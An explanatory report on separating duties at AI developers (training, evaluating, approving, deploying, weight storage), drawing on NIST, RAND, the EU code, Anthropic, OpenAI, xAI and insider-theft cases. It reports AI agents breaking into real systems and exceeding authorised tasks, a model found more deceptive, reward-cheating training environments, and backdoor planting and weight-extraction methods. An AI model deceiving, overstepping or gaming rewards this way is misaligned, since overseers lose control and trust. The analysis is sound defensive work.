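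RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and defines five levels of protection, which RAND describes as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A company can require two people to approve copying a file, but two-person approval protects insights poorly because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation, which involves no operation to approve.

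### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary and considers its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

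Several of the chapter's aims relate to separation of duty. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, lists protection against insider threats and protection of unreleased model parameters among its security measures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that developers should prevent unauthorised releases as well as theft, and restrict account sharing.

A developer could try to protect against insiders by dividing duties, checking employees' backgrounds or monitoring what they do. It therefore can't determine from that aim alone whether Ana may hold two roles.

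The code comes closer to dividing duties in its governance rules. According to the law firm BCLP, it suggests a clear allocation of responsibility for overseeing systemic risk and for assurance, with senior managers handling oversight where appropriate. Assurance normally means checking that the company's risk management works. This allocation would help an investigator find out who failed, but it protects against a bad decision only if the person giving the assurance did not also make the decision.

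Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If most leading developers came to require that two people be involved in copying weights, this principle might put pressure on the rest to do the same. That is an inference from a general principle, and a signatory could dispute it.

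According to BCLP, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. This is valuable, but it doesn't replace internal separation, because if Ana trained the model, tested it and wrote up the results by herself, the AI Office would be reading her account of her own work.

### Who decides at Anthropic?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company matches its safeguards to the dangers of its models. Under the version in force in May 2025, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to a Responsible Scaling Officer.

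That version also divided the decision about whether a model was safely below a danger threshold. Anthropic would first compile a report with the test findings, the argument that the model fell below the threshold and recommendations on deployment. The report then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for the final decision. This resembles two-person approval, but the officer's involvement adds much only if the officer is willing and able to refuse a chief executive who wants to release the model.

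Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February and still calls it a voluntary framework. Under version 3.2, adopted in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The Trust is a body of trustees that helps choose the company's board.

Anthropic selects the reviewer and the Trust approves the selection. This separates duties for choosing a reviewer, not for releasing a checkpoint. A company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, but here the Trust would also have to accept that choice.

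Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among its outside testers. But dividing the work doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a problem. After its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its own audits before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

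### Security changes in August 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response to those incidents, along with security work that mostly began in April. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This resembles RAND's recommendation that nobody should have persistent access, but it only limits access. The post doesn't give the number of remaining accounts or mention a rule that two people must approve a copy.

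The company also uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. Automated review is useful because fatigue and deference to senior colleagues don't affect it. Whether it separates duties depends on who can change the program, as Sandhu recognized with software that approves payments. The post has no information on whether a second person must approve these changes too.

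Anthropic reports that some of its training environments, the automatically scored tasks on which it trains models, had flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month. It asked their owners to test and fix them, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before anyone could use it in another training run. During this work it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

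This is much like having one employee prepare a payment and another approve it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes made the familiar mistake of dismissing the software's warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. In the post, Anthropic describes owners and reviewers as different groups but doesn't state a rule that owners may never review their own environments.

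Anthropic's advice to outside evaluators has a similar omission. The July incidents happened because someone had left internet access open in a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It doesn't ask that the check be done by someone other than the person who set up the environment, though this would add little work.

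### What companies keep private

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of having central records of all the company's critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Such records could supply the history that an object-based rule needs. But Anthropic describes the goal as monitoring, which might not detect that Ana approved her own checkpoint until after the release.

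In another project, the company has built a prototype that checks whether a running model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. If it works reliably, a developer could confirm that the checkpoint in service is the approved one without relying on the Deployer's word.

Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid informing attackers about its defences. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Trust. The absence of a two-person rule from the public version is therefore weak evidence that the company has no such rule. Anthropic may well require two people to copy its weights without announcing it.

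A company has better reason to keep some details secret than others. Publishing the approvers' names would help an attacker choose whom to bribe or impersonate. If the company published its rule that making a copy requires two approvals, a thief would learn mainly that he needs a partner, and outsiders could judge whether the company has the rule at all.

"Not published" in the table below means that the document gives no such rule, whatever the company does in practice.

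| Document | Duties divided | Kind of rule | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AC-5 | The organisation chooses; access control and audit are the named example | Static or dynamic, at the organisation's choice | None in the control itself |
| NIST, dual authorization | None; two people authorise one command | Two-person approval | None in the control itself |
| RAND, level 3 | Copying weights and changing sensitive code | Approval by two or more people, plus security review | An outside team tests the defences, using employee credentials |
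| RAND, level 4 | Changing access code and reaching the machines | 24-hour delay; no pair may enter without further approval or validation | As at level 3 |
| European Commission, code of practice | Risk oversight and assurance | Clear allocation of responsibility, with a general aim of stopping insiders | The AI Office receives a report before the model goes on the market |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.2 | Selecting and approving outside reviewers | Company selects, Trust approves | Outside review of Risk Reports if the Trust requests it |
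| Anthropic, August 2026 post | Repairing and reviewing training environments | Review before reuse; bar on reviewing one's own work not published | Not published for these reviews |
| Anthropic, August 2026 post | Access to weights | Fewer accounts with standing access; two-person rule not published | Not published for weight access |

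## Should the person who trains a model also evaluate it or approve its release?

NIST, RAND and the EU's code of practice leave the invented developer to decide whether Ana may test or approve a checkpoint she trained. She shouldn't be the one who passes it or signs its release. But she could still do both jobs for checkpoints that Ben or Chen trained, and whoever tests her checkpoint will need her help.

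Four pairs of jobs matter on the path to release: training and evaluating, training and approving, evaluating and approving, and approving and deploying. A rule that only stops someone from using two roles in the same session still lets one person do both jobs in any of these pairs, because the checkpoint is still in storage when they come back in the other role.

### Training and evaluating

If Ana evaluates a checkpoint she trained, the most likely problem is an honest mistake. Suppose she trained it to refuse requests for help with weapons, and all her examples were in English. If she didn't think of other languages while training, she probably won't think of them while testing. The checkpoint passes and she believes the result. Ben might test it in French because he has different habits.

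Ana also wants the checkpoint to pass. She may have spent months on it, and other people are waiting to release it. A trainer with a deadline has an obvious reason to stop testing once the results look good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns that commercial incentives can push AI companies into a race to the bottom. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. However, a rival's general opinion and an allegation in a new lawsuit are not evidence about how individual testers behave.

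If Ana wanted to cheat, she could train the checkpoint on the test questions, so that it passed without being any safer. She could also hide a backdoor or a secret loyalty in it. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains some trigger, such as a particular phrase. A *secret loyalty* is a concealed tendency to serve one person or group at everyone else's expense. If she also wrote the tests, she could leave out any that would reveal what she had hidden.

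Ben doesn't know what to leave out, but he doesn't know what to look for either. If each of his test prompts independently has a probability q of setting off the backdoor, the probability that n prompts all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If q is one in a million, Ben has about a 99% chance of missing it with 10,000 prompts. He would need roughly 693,000 prompts for an even chance of triggering it at least once, and he would then have to recognise the strange answer as more than a glitch.

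He has a better chance of catching sabotage if he looks at how Ana trained the model. He might notice data that nobody can account for, or a training step that wasn't in the plan. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups now assessing OpenAI's models, is doing something similar. According to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine both how models behave in tests and whether training gave them an incentive to subvert their developers. OpenAI will give it training data, checkpoints and records of interventions during training. Apollo is looking for models that work against their developer, rather than employees who planted something, but the same records could help with both.

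### Training and approving

Now suppose Ben evaluates the checkpoint and Ana approves it. Even excellent work by Ben may make no difference. If he reports that the model sometimes conceals what it has done, Ana may remember fixing a similar problem last year, decide in good faith that this one is minor, and approve the checkpoint. If she is dishonest, she can approve it despite a failed test, or before Ben has run any tests.

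A separate approver would have to notice that the test results belong to a different checkpoint, that a failure is still unresolved, or that Ana has explained a failure away without a new test to support her. Most of these problems are easier to find than a backdoor. Judging the results is harder, because a new model is often better in one respect and worse in another.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model in October as planned. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope or for telling users what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*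 adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify them.

The model had also improved in that it was less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Someone who had spent months training the model to persist would have been badly placed to judge whether the training had gone too far.

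The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercially important release, but weaker evidence for separated duties. Mint credits OpenAI's safety team with finding the problems, which suggests the company divides the work to some extent. But none of these reports identifies who made the final decision or shows whether the safety team could have stopped the release over the objections of the people who trained the model. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons for caution, since its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Outsiders heard about this model because it failed, and they would probably not have heard about one that passed because its tests were weak.

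### Evaluating and approving

If Ben evaluates the checkpoint and also approves it, nobody else has to read his results. His testing software may have crashed halfway through and recorded no harmful answers, and he mistook that for a pass. Or a manager may have pressured him, and he recorded a pass without running any tests.

If Ben is too lenient, Ana will probably keep quiet, even though she knows the checkpoint better than anyone and seems well placed to notice. She has a reason to complain only if he wrongly *fails* it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, saw the same problem with the financial models that banks use. It warned that the people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them (OCC, 2011).

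A separate approver would have to notice what is missing from Ben's report, which is harder than checking what is in it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to make sure that test results mean much outside the settings of the test. An approver can ask whether Ben's settings resemble the ones customers will use, a question Ben is less likely to ask because he chose the settings.

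This pair is probably less dangerous than the first two, because the trainer is still a different person. A company can also ignore an evaluator who has no power over releases, which is a good reason to give evaluators some. The developer can let Ben block a release without letting him authorise one. A release would then need both a pass from Ben and a signature from Chen, so either of them could stop it alone.

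### Approving and deploying

Chen, who approves the checkpoint, might also deploy it. He could mistakenly deploy the wrong file, or the right file without its safeguards, and not notice because he remembers approving it. He could also deliberately approve an untested checkpoint at night and release it to customers by morning.

A second person would have to notice a difference between what Chen signed and what is running. Software can compare the hashes, but a model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same.

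The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before it reads the user's message. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then repeatedly brought up "white genocide". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and said someone had circumvented its review process for prompts.

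Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok had also briefly censored some sources that February, and that xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too. If xAI tightened its review after February, the changes weren't enough to prevent the later incident.

xAI's statement, which IT-Online quotes, promised three things:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
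- It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Of xAI's measures, only the promised further checks would separate duties. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders spot a bad instruction if xAI actually uses the prompt it publishes, and the monitoring team can act only after Grok has answered.

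The incident shows that a review step protects little if an employee can bypass it. It doesn't show which rule would have helped, because xAI didn't disclose who made the change, and outsiders can't tell whether one person acted alone or held a role that allowed the bypass. The case also concerns only a prompt, so it doesn't show whether xAI separates training from evaluation.

### What each rule leaves open

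A per-checkpoint rule still works after someone changes roles, but it allows some things that a static rule would prevent.

| What might happen | Static rule | Session rule | Per-checkpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person does both jobs in a pair on the same checkpoint | Stops it until the person changes roles | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| Ana evaluates Chen's checkpoint, then trains her own to pass the same tests | Stops it until she changes roles | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
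| Ana and Chen pass each other's checkpoints as a favour | Stops it while both are Trainers | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| A Deployer changes the prompt of an approved model | Stops it only if the change needs a new approval | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the change needs a new approval |

Even if Ana is honest, she may remember which test questions the last checkpoint got wrong and train the next one to answer them correctly. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret from everyone who trains models.

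Exchanging favours is harder to prevent at a company of three people. A larger developer could choose evaluators at random. If ten people were eligible to evaluate Ana's checkpoint, she would have a one in ten chance of getting the colleague with whom she had agreed to exchange favours.

Keeping all four pairs of duties separate takes three people per checkpoint. Ana can train it, Ben can evaluate and deploy it, and Chen can approve it. A very small company might have to let the same person evaluate and approve a checkpoint. Two people are then enough, because Ben can do both of those jobs while Ana trains and deploys.

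### The case against a rigid split

The best argument against keeping trainers out of evaluation is that it can make the evaluation worse, because Ben may not know how to get the most out of Ana's model. Drawing out what a model can do, called *elicitation*, may take a particular style of prompt, access to the right tools, or an earlier snapshot that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. If Ben doesn't know this, he may report that the model is safe when he has only used it badly.

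AI developers seem to accept this when they bring in outsiders. OpenAI gives its outside assessors model checkpoints, source code and training data, and lets them talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. OpenAI told ITPro that this gives assessors the context to find failures it hadn't anticipated. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Neither company has given a figure for how much testers miss without such help, and a colleague like Ben would start with a smaller gap than an outsider.

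Simon and Zurko raised the other objection, that static rules are too rigid for people who have good reason to do both jobs. A per-checkpoint rule avoids this rigidity, but the developer must write it carefully if it is also to address the argument about elicitation. A rule that kept Ana from running any test on her own checkpoint would lose her knowledge where it was most useful. The developer should therefore split the Evaluator's permission into running tests, which Ana may do on her own checkpoint, and signing the evaluation, which she may not. The history check that stops trainers from approving their own checkpoints can also stop them from signing those checkpoints' evaluations.

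Ana can show Ben which prompts work, run tests herself and give him the results. Ben then has to add his own tests, because Ana might suggest only tests she expects the model to pass. Even so, he may defer to her because she knows more, and no rule about permissions will prevent that.

### How banks check their models

Banks have dealt with this problem for longer. They use statistical models to estimate things like the risk on a loan, and US regulators expect them to *validate* each model, which means checking that it works as intended and finding its limits.

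The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the best-known guidance on this in April 2011. Many people still cite it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, but it is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's version, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7.

| Question | 2011 guidance, rescinded | 2026 guidance, in force |
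|---|---|---|
| Who should validate a model? | Generally people who neither developed nor use it and have no stake in the result | People with expertise, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to get changes made |
| May developers take part? | Yes, if an independent party reviews their work critically and does more of its own | Developers may test the model, and validators assess those tests |
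| What if the bank can't validate before use? | Document this, tell users and senior managers, and add other controls | Tell the people affected, pay more attention to the model's limitations, and consider limiting or monitoring its use |
| What if validators find serious flaws? | Forbid use or constrain it very tightly until someone fixes them; reject the model if nobody can | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model |

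The OCC's 2011 arrangement for developers would suit Ana and Ben almost exactly. The OCC thought that developers and users might do some validation work most effectively, but that a bank couldn't treat a model's developer as an objective or sole source of information about it. It wanted validators to have incentives, competence and influence. Separating Ben from Ana improves his incentives but not his competence, and he has no influence if managers can ignore him.

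The OCC also said that independence was not an end in itself, and that a bank should judge it by actions and outcomes. One sign of influence was a record of cases in which validation had led the bank to change a model or how it used one. An AI developer could keep a similar record. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would belong in it, though a single case is limited evidence.

The 2026 guidance is looser and has no equivalent of the 2011 statement that validators should generally not be responsible for developing or using the model. The Federal Reserve now says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. It still mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. Where a bank's internal auditors are involved, they generally check whether the whole process works instead of repeating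 the validators' tests.

The guidance also isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they may still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. So it doesn't cover a bank's own chatbot or the company that trained it. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of both kinds of AI.

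The comparison supports separating the roles for each model more than separating them for a person's whole career, since even the stricter 2011 wording seems to allow someone who develops one model to validate another. It doesn't prove that separation works, because the regulators revised their guidance in light of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and give no figures for how many errors independent validators catch.

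Banks also have an advantage over AI developers because they can compare a model's predictions with what later happens. If a credit model is too optimistic, the bank eventually sees the defaults. An AI developer is trying to catch rare and possibly disastrous behaviour before it happens, so it has fewer chances to discover that an evaluator was too lenient. The developer therefore has a reason to be stricter about independence than banking regulators now are.

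### Evaluators from outside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a stronger form of independence. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

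Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

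METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be reasonable, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

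OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. thezvi objects that the projects are short, that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within one large training run and on agreed terms. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, so if it later judged the resulting model, it would partly be reviewing its own advice.

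Money can also weaken an outsider's independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, for evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, a colleague like Ben, whose salary comes entirely from the developer, is hardly independent. OpenAI at least acknowledges the problem, since *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

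Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the remaining staff may be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

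Under these announcements, evaluators have the power to investigate and report. This helps separate evaluation from training, but the company still approves releases, so an embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem has to persuade someone inside the company to act on it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would get information on how evaluation results affect release decisions.

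## Which duties should be kept from the people who run weight storage?

Separating training, evaluation and approval helps keep a bad checkpoint from the public, but it doesn't prevent theft of the weights. A thief needs only a readable copy. If one permission is enough to make that copy, no exclusion rule can require a second person, because such rules can only divide a task that needs at least two permissions.

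### Turning one step into two

The invented developer can add a step by encrypting the weights. If w stands for the weights and K for a key, storage then contains only the encrypted file

$$c = E_K(w)$$

The Storage Administrator can copy c, and the Key Custodian can allow the use of K. A thief now needs both permissions, so the developer can make theft require two people by assigning these roles to different people.

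The storage system usually encrypts the file with a one-off *data key*, has the key service encrypt that key, and stores the encrypted key beside the file. To open the file, someone sends the encrypted key to the service, which returns it decrypted. Someone with a stolen copy of the file therefore needs only one approved request to be able to decrypt it at any time afterward.

The split fails if the Storage Administrator can give himself the Key Custodian's permission, so the two-person check has to count what people could grant themselves. Let grants(p) be the permissions that a holder of p can hand out, including to himself. The developer should start with each person's listed permissions and keep adding what that person can grant:

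$$P_0(u) = \text{permissions}(u), \qquad P_{i+1}(u) = P_i(u) \,\cup \bigcup_{p \,\in\, P_i(u)} \text{grants}(p)$$

When a round adds no new permissions, the developer runs the two-person check on the resulting set. For the Storage Administrator, the first round adds permission to read and write the stored files. If storage and the key service take their access rules from one system that he administers, the round also adds permission to decrypt the files, and he can steal the weights alone. The two services therefore need different administrators. The same calculation would reveal the risk from a help desk worker who can reset the Key Custodian's password.

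Forgotten copies are the other weak point, because a thief can steal an unencrypted copy from a research server without involving the Key Custodian. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report with the five security levels, accepts at level 2 that researchers may have several untracked copies on the internal network, as long as every copy meets the same requirements. At level 3 it recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places where employees can't simply make another copy.

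Alternatively, the developer can leave copying as a single step and require two people to approve each export. The request should give the file's hash, the destination, the number of copies and an expiry date. If Ben approves only "a copy of A", Ana can send it to the new data centre or to a server of her own. Nevo and colleagues also want approved copies to stay inside the company's access control system, which rules out Ana's own server.

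Approval and encryption work well together. Software enforces the approval, so a technician can get around it by pulling a disk out of a machine, but he can't read the disk if the developer has encrypted it.

### The person who reads weights every day

Neither method stops someone who legitimately works with decrypted weights from copying them. Suppose Ana debugs training runs and needs to read the weights. Once the Storage Administrator has properly supplied the file and the Key Custodian has properly approved her use of the key, she can copy whatever she can read.

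Nevo and colleagues warn that direct read access "enables trivial copying". At level 3, they would generally deny it even to authorised users, except on an isolated network that nobody can carry storage devices into or out of. They admit that many existing workflows don't meet this standard, including some used for debugging and *interpretability* research, which studies how a model works internally.

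For fine-tuning, they would give researchers two functions instead. One takes inputs in the model's numerical form and returns the last layer's output. The other takes *gradients* for the last layer (numbers showing how the error would change if that layer's output changed slightly) and returns gradients for the inputs. A researcher can do a good deal of training this way without seeing any weights.

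Such functions need careful review because even one that looks harmless can leak all the weights. A function that returns one weight at a time is an obvious case. Less obviously, Nevo and colleagues point out that an engineer can extract the weights if she may choose any *loss function*, the formula for measuring a model's error. Ana could define the "error" as the value of weight number 1, read the answer, and go on to weight number 2. A 1-terabyte model with 16 bits per weight has 500 billion weights, which she could extract in under six days at a million queries a second. The security team should therefore approve these functions, rather than the researchers who want to use them.

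### Copying and decrypting

Suppose Ben is both Storage Administrator and Key Custodian. He could steal every checkpoint the developer has, and every one it trains later. Since the danger doesn't depend on any particular checkpoint or session, these two roles need a static rule.

A session rule would let a storage administrator copy an encrypted weight file on Monday and decrypt it on Tuesday. A per-checkpoint rule could stop administrators from decrypting files they had copied, but only if the system had recorded the copy. Someone who runs the storage can probably copy a backup or a whole disk without the release system recording it.

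The static rule still has a gap when people change jobs. If Ben copies the encrypted files in March and becomes Key Custodian in June, he never holds both roles at once, but he ends up with both the files and access to their keys. Before giving him the new role, the developer should re-encrypt its stored files with new keys and destroy the old keys, so that any copies he kept are useless. The opposite move is safer, because a former Key Custodian brings nothing useful to the storage job if she was never able to copy a key out of the key service.

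### Swapping the file

Suppose Chen is both Storage Administrator and Release Approver. He signs checkpoint A, which Ben has tested, then replaces it with a different file of the same name, so customers get a model that nobody tested.

A hash check at deployment stops a simple substitution, because the serving machine rejects any file whose hash isn't in a signed approval. But Chen is also an approver, so he can sign an approval for the substitute. The machine should also require an evaluation of the same hash, signed by someone else. Chen doesn't have an evaluation for the substitute because Ben never tested it.

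If the developer has built both checks, the conflict applies checkpoint by checkpoint, and Chen may approve files that he hasn't written or replaced. Otherwise, the developer needs a static rule. It may prefer a static rule even with both checks, because a Storage Administrator moves many files, and a per-checkpoint rule that counted every move would soon bar him from most approvals.

Combining storage with training is worse, because a Trainer can make a convincing substitute. Ana could train A honestly, wait for Ben to pass it, and then replace it with a near-copy that behaves differently only when its input contains a trigger. A Storage Administrator who can't train models would struggle to make such a copy.

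The developer first has to make sure that Ana can't do this with the Trainer role alone. Her write permission should let her save new checkpoints but not alter old ones, so that only a Storage Administrator can overwrite A. The conflict is then tied to the checkpoint again, so whoever trained A may not change the stored file. A session rule is also useful for this pair, because a faulty training script running with Ana's storage permissions could overwrite every checkpoint the company has. Keeping those permissions off while she trains prevents this.

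Hashes and signatures deal with some of these problems much better than others.

| What someone might do | Does the check at deployment stop it? | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace A after its evaluation | Yes | A backup, since the culprit can still delete A |
| Sign and serve an untested file | Only if the check requires a separate evaluator's signature | Different people to evaluate and approve |
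| Replace A just before Chen fine-tunes it | No, because Ben and Chen will sign the new checkpoint's own hash | A hash check whenever a training job loads a file |
| Change the software that does the checking | No | Two-person approval for changes to that software |
| Steal a copy of A | No, because the copy has the same hash and never reaches deployment | Split custody or export approval |

Replacing the parent checkpoint is the easiest of these to overlook. Chen believes he is fine-tuning A, but the job loads Ana's altered version, and every later signature is genuine. A provenance record would contain the hash of the altered parent, but someone has to compare it with the hash of A to notice the replacement.

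The check works only if the serving machine hashes the bytes it loads into memory. If it hashes the file and then reads it again, someone can swap the file in between. The developer must also keep the keys for signing approvals away from the Key Custodian. Many key services store signing keys alongside other keys, and a custodian who could use Chen's signing key could approve a release in his name.

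### Erasing the record

If Ben were both Storage Administrator and Log Keeper, he could copy a checkpoint and delete the log entry for the copy. The conflict is permanent, so it needs a static rule. A session rule would only delay the deletion, and a per-checkpoint rule would rely on the record he can edit. This is also the only pair of roles that NIST names.

The Key Custodian shouldn't keep the logs either, since a record of decryption requests may be the only sign that someone used a key at an odd hour. The developer can cover all three roles with one static rule on {Storage Administrator, Key Custodian, Log Keeper} and n = 2. This rule requires three people, so even Ana, Ben and Chen can comply.

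Job changes cause trouble here too, because a Storage Administrator who becomes Log Keeper can remove last year's entries. The remedy is to make old entries hard to alter for anyone. In a *hash chain*, the system calculates a hash for each log entry e from the entry itself and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

The two bars mean the system joins the two pieces before hashing them. If Ben deletes entry 40, the hashes no longer match from that point on. He could recalculate them all, so someone outside his control needs a copy of the latest hash. This could be an auditor who receives it every evening.

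At level 2, Nevo and colleagues ask for logs that accept new entries but no edits. At level 4, they suggest sending entries to a network whose only connection is a *data diode*, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. Neither measure helps if the Log Keeper switches off recording before the theft, so a gap in the log should alert someone else.

### Two engineers who took files

Insiders have taken valuable files from AI developers, but the two best-documented cases didn't involve people who ran storage. They are better evidence about people with read access and about logs than about split custody.

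A jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of economic espionage because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade secret convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria sentenced him on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

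Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and the job gave him access to confidential information about its supercomputing data centres, so he didn't need to break in. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* describes this as "privileged access". In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files from his personal cloud account to his own computer.

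An exclusion rule would probably not have stopped him. He only had to read documents that his job let him read and send them out, so there was no second role to keep from him. Splitting storage from keys would have made no difference, because he was allowed to read the files. Requiring a second person to approve uploads to outside accounts might have helped. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors counted more than 500 files over roughly a year, so a colleague would have had many chances to ask why he was uploading them. But engineers share documents all day, and would soon approve such requests without reading them. A company exports full model weights much less often, so the approver is more likely to pay attention.

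Ding's theft succeeded, though it may not have taken unusual skill. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At the sentencing, however, the judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort".

Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China promoting his company, he had an intern scan his Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office. Any rule that requires two people in a room can fail the same way if it is enforced by counting badges, because one person can scan two.

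In the other case, xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. (He isn't the Li who wrote about separation of duty.) xAI's *Complaint* (2025) gives only the company's side. It describes him as one of the first 20 or so engineers, and says he helped to develop and train Grok and had access to components across the company's entire technology stack. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned, and that he had already accepted a job at OpenAI.

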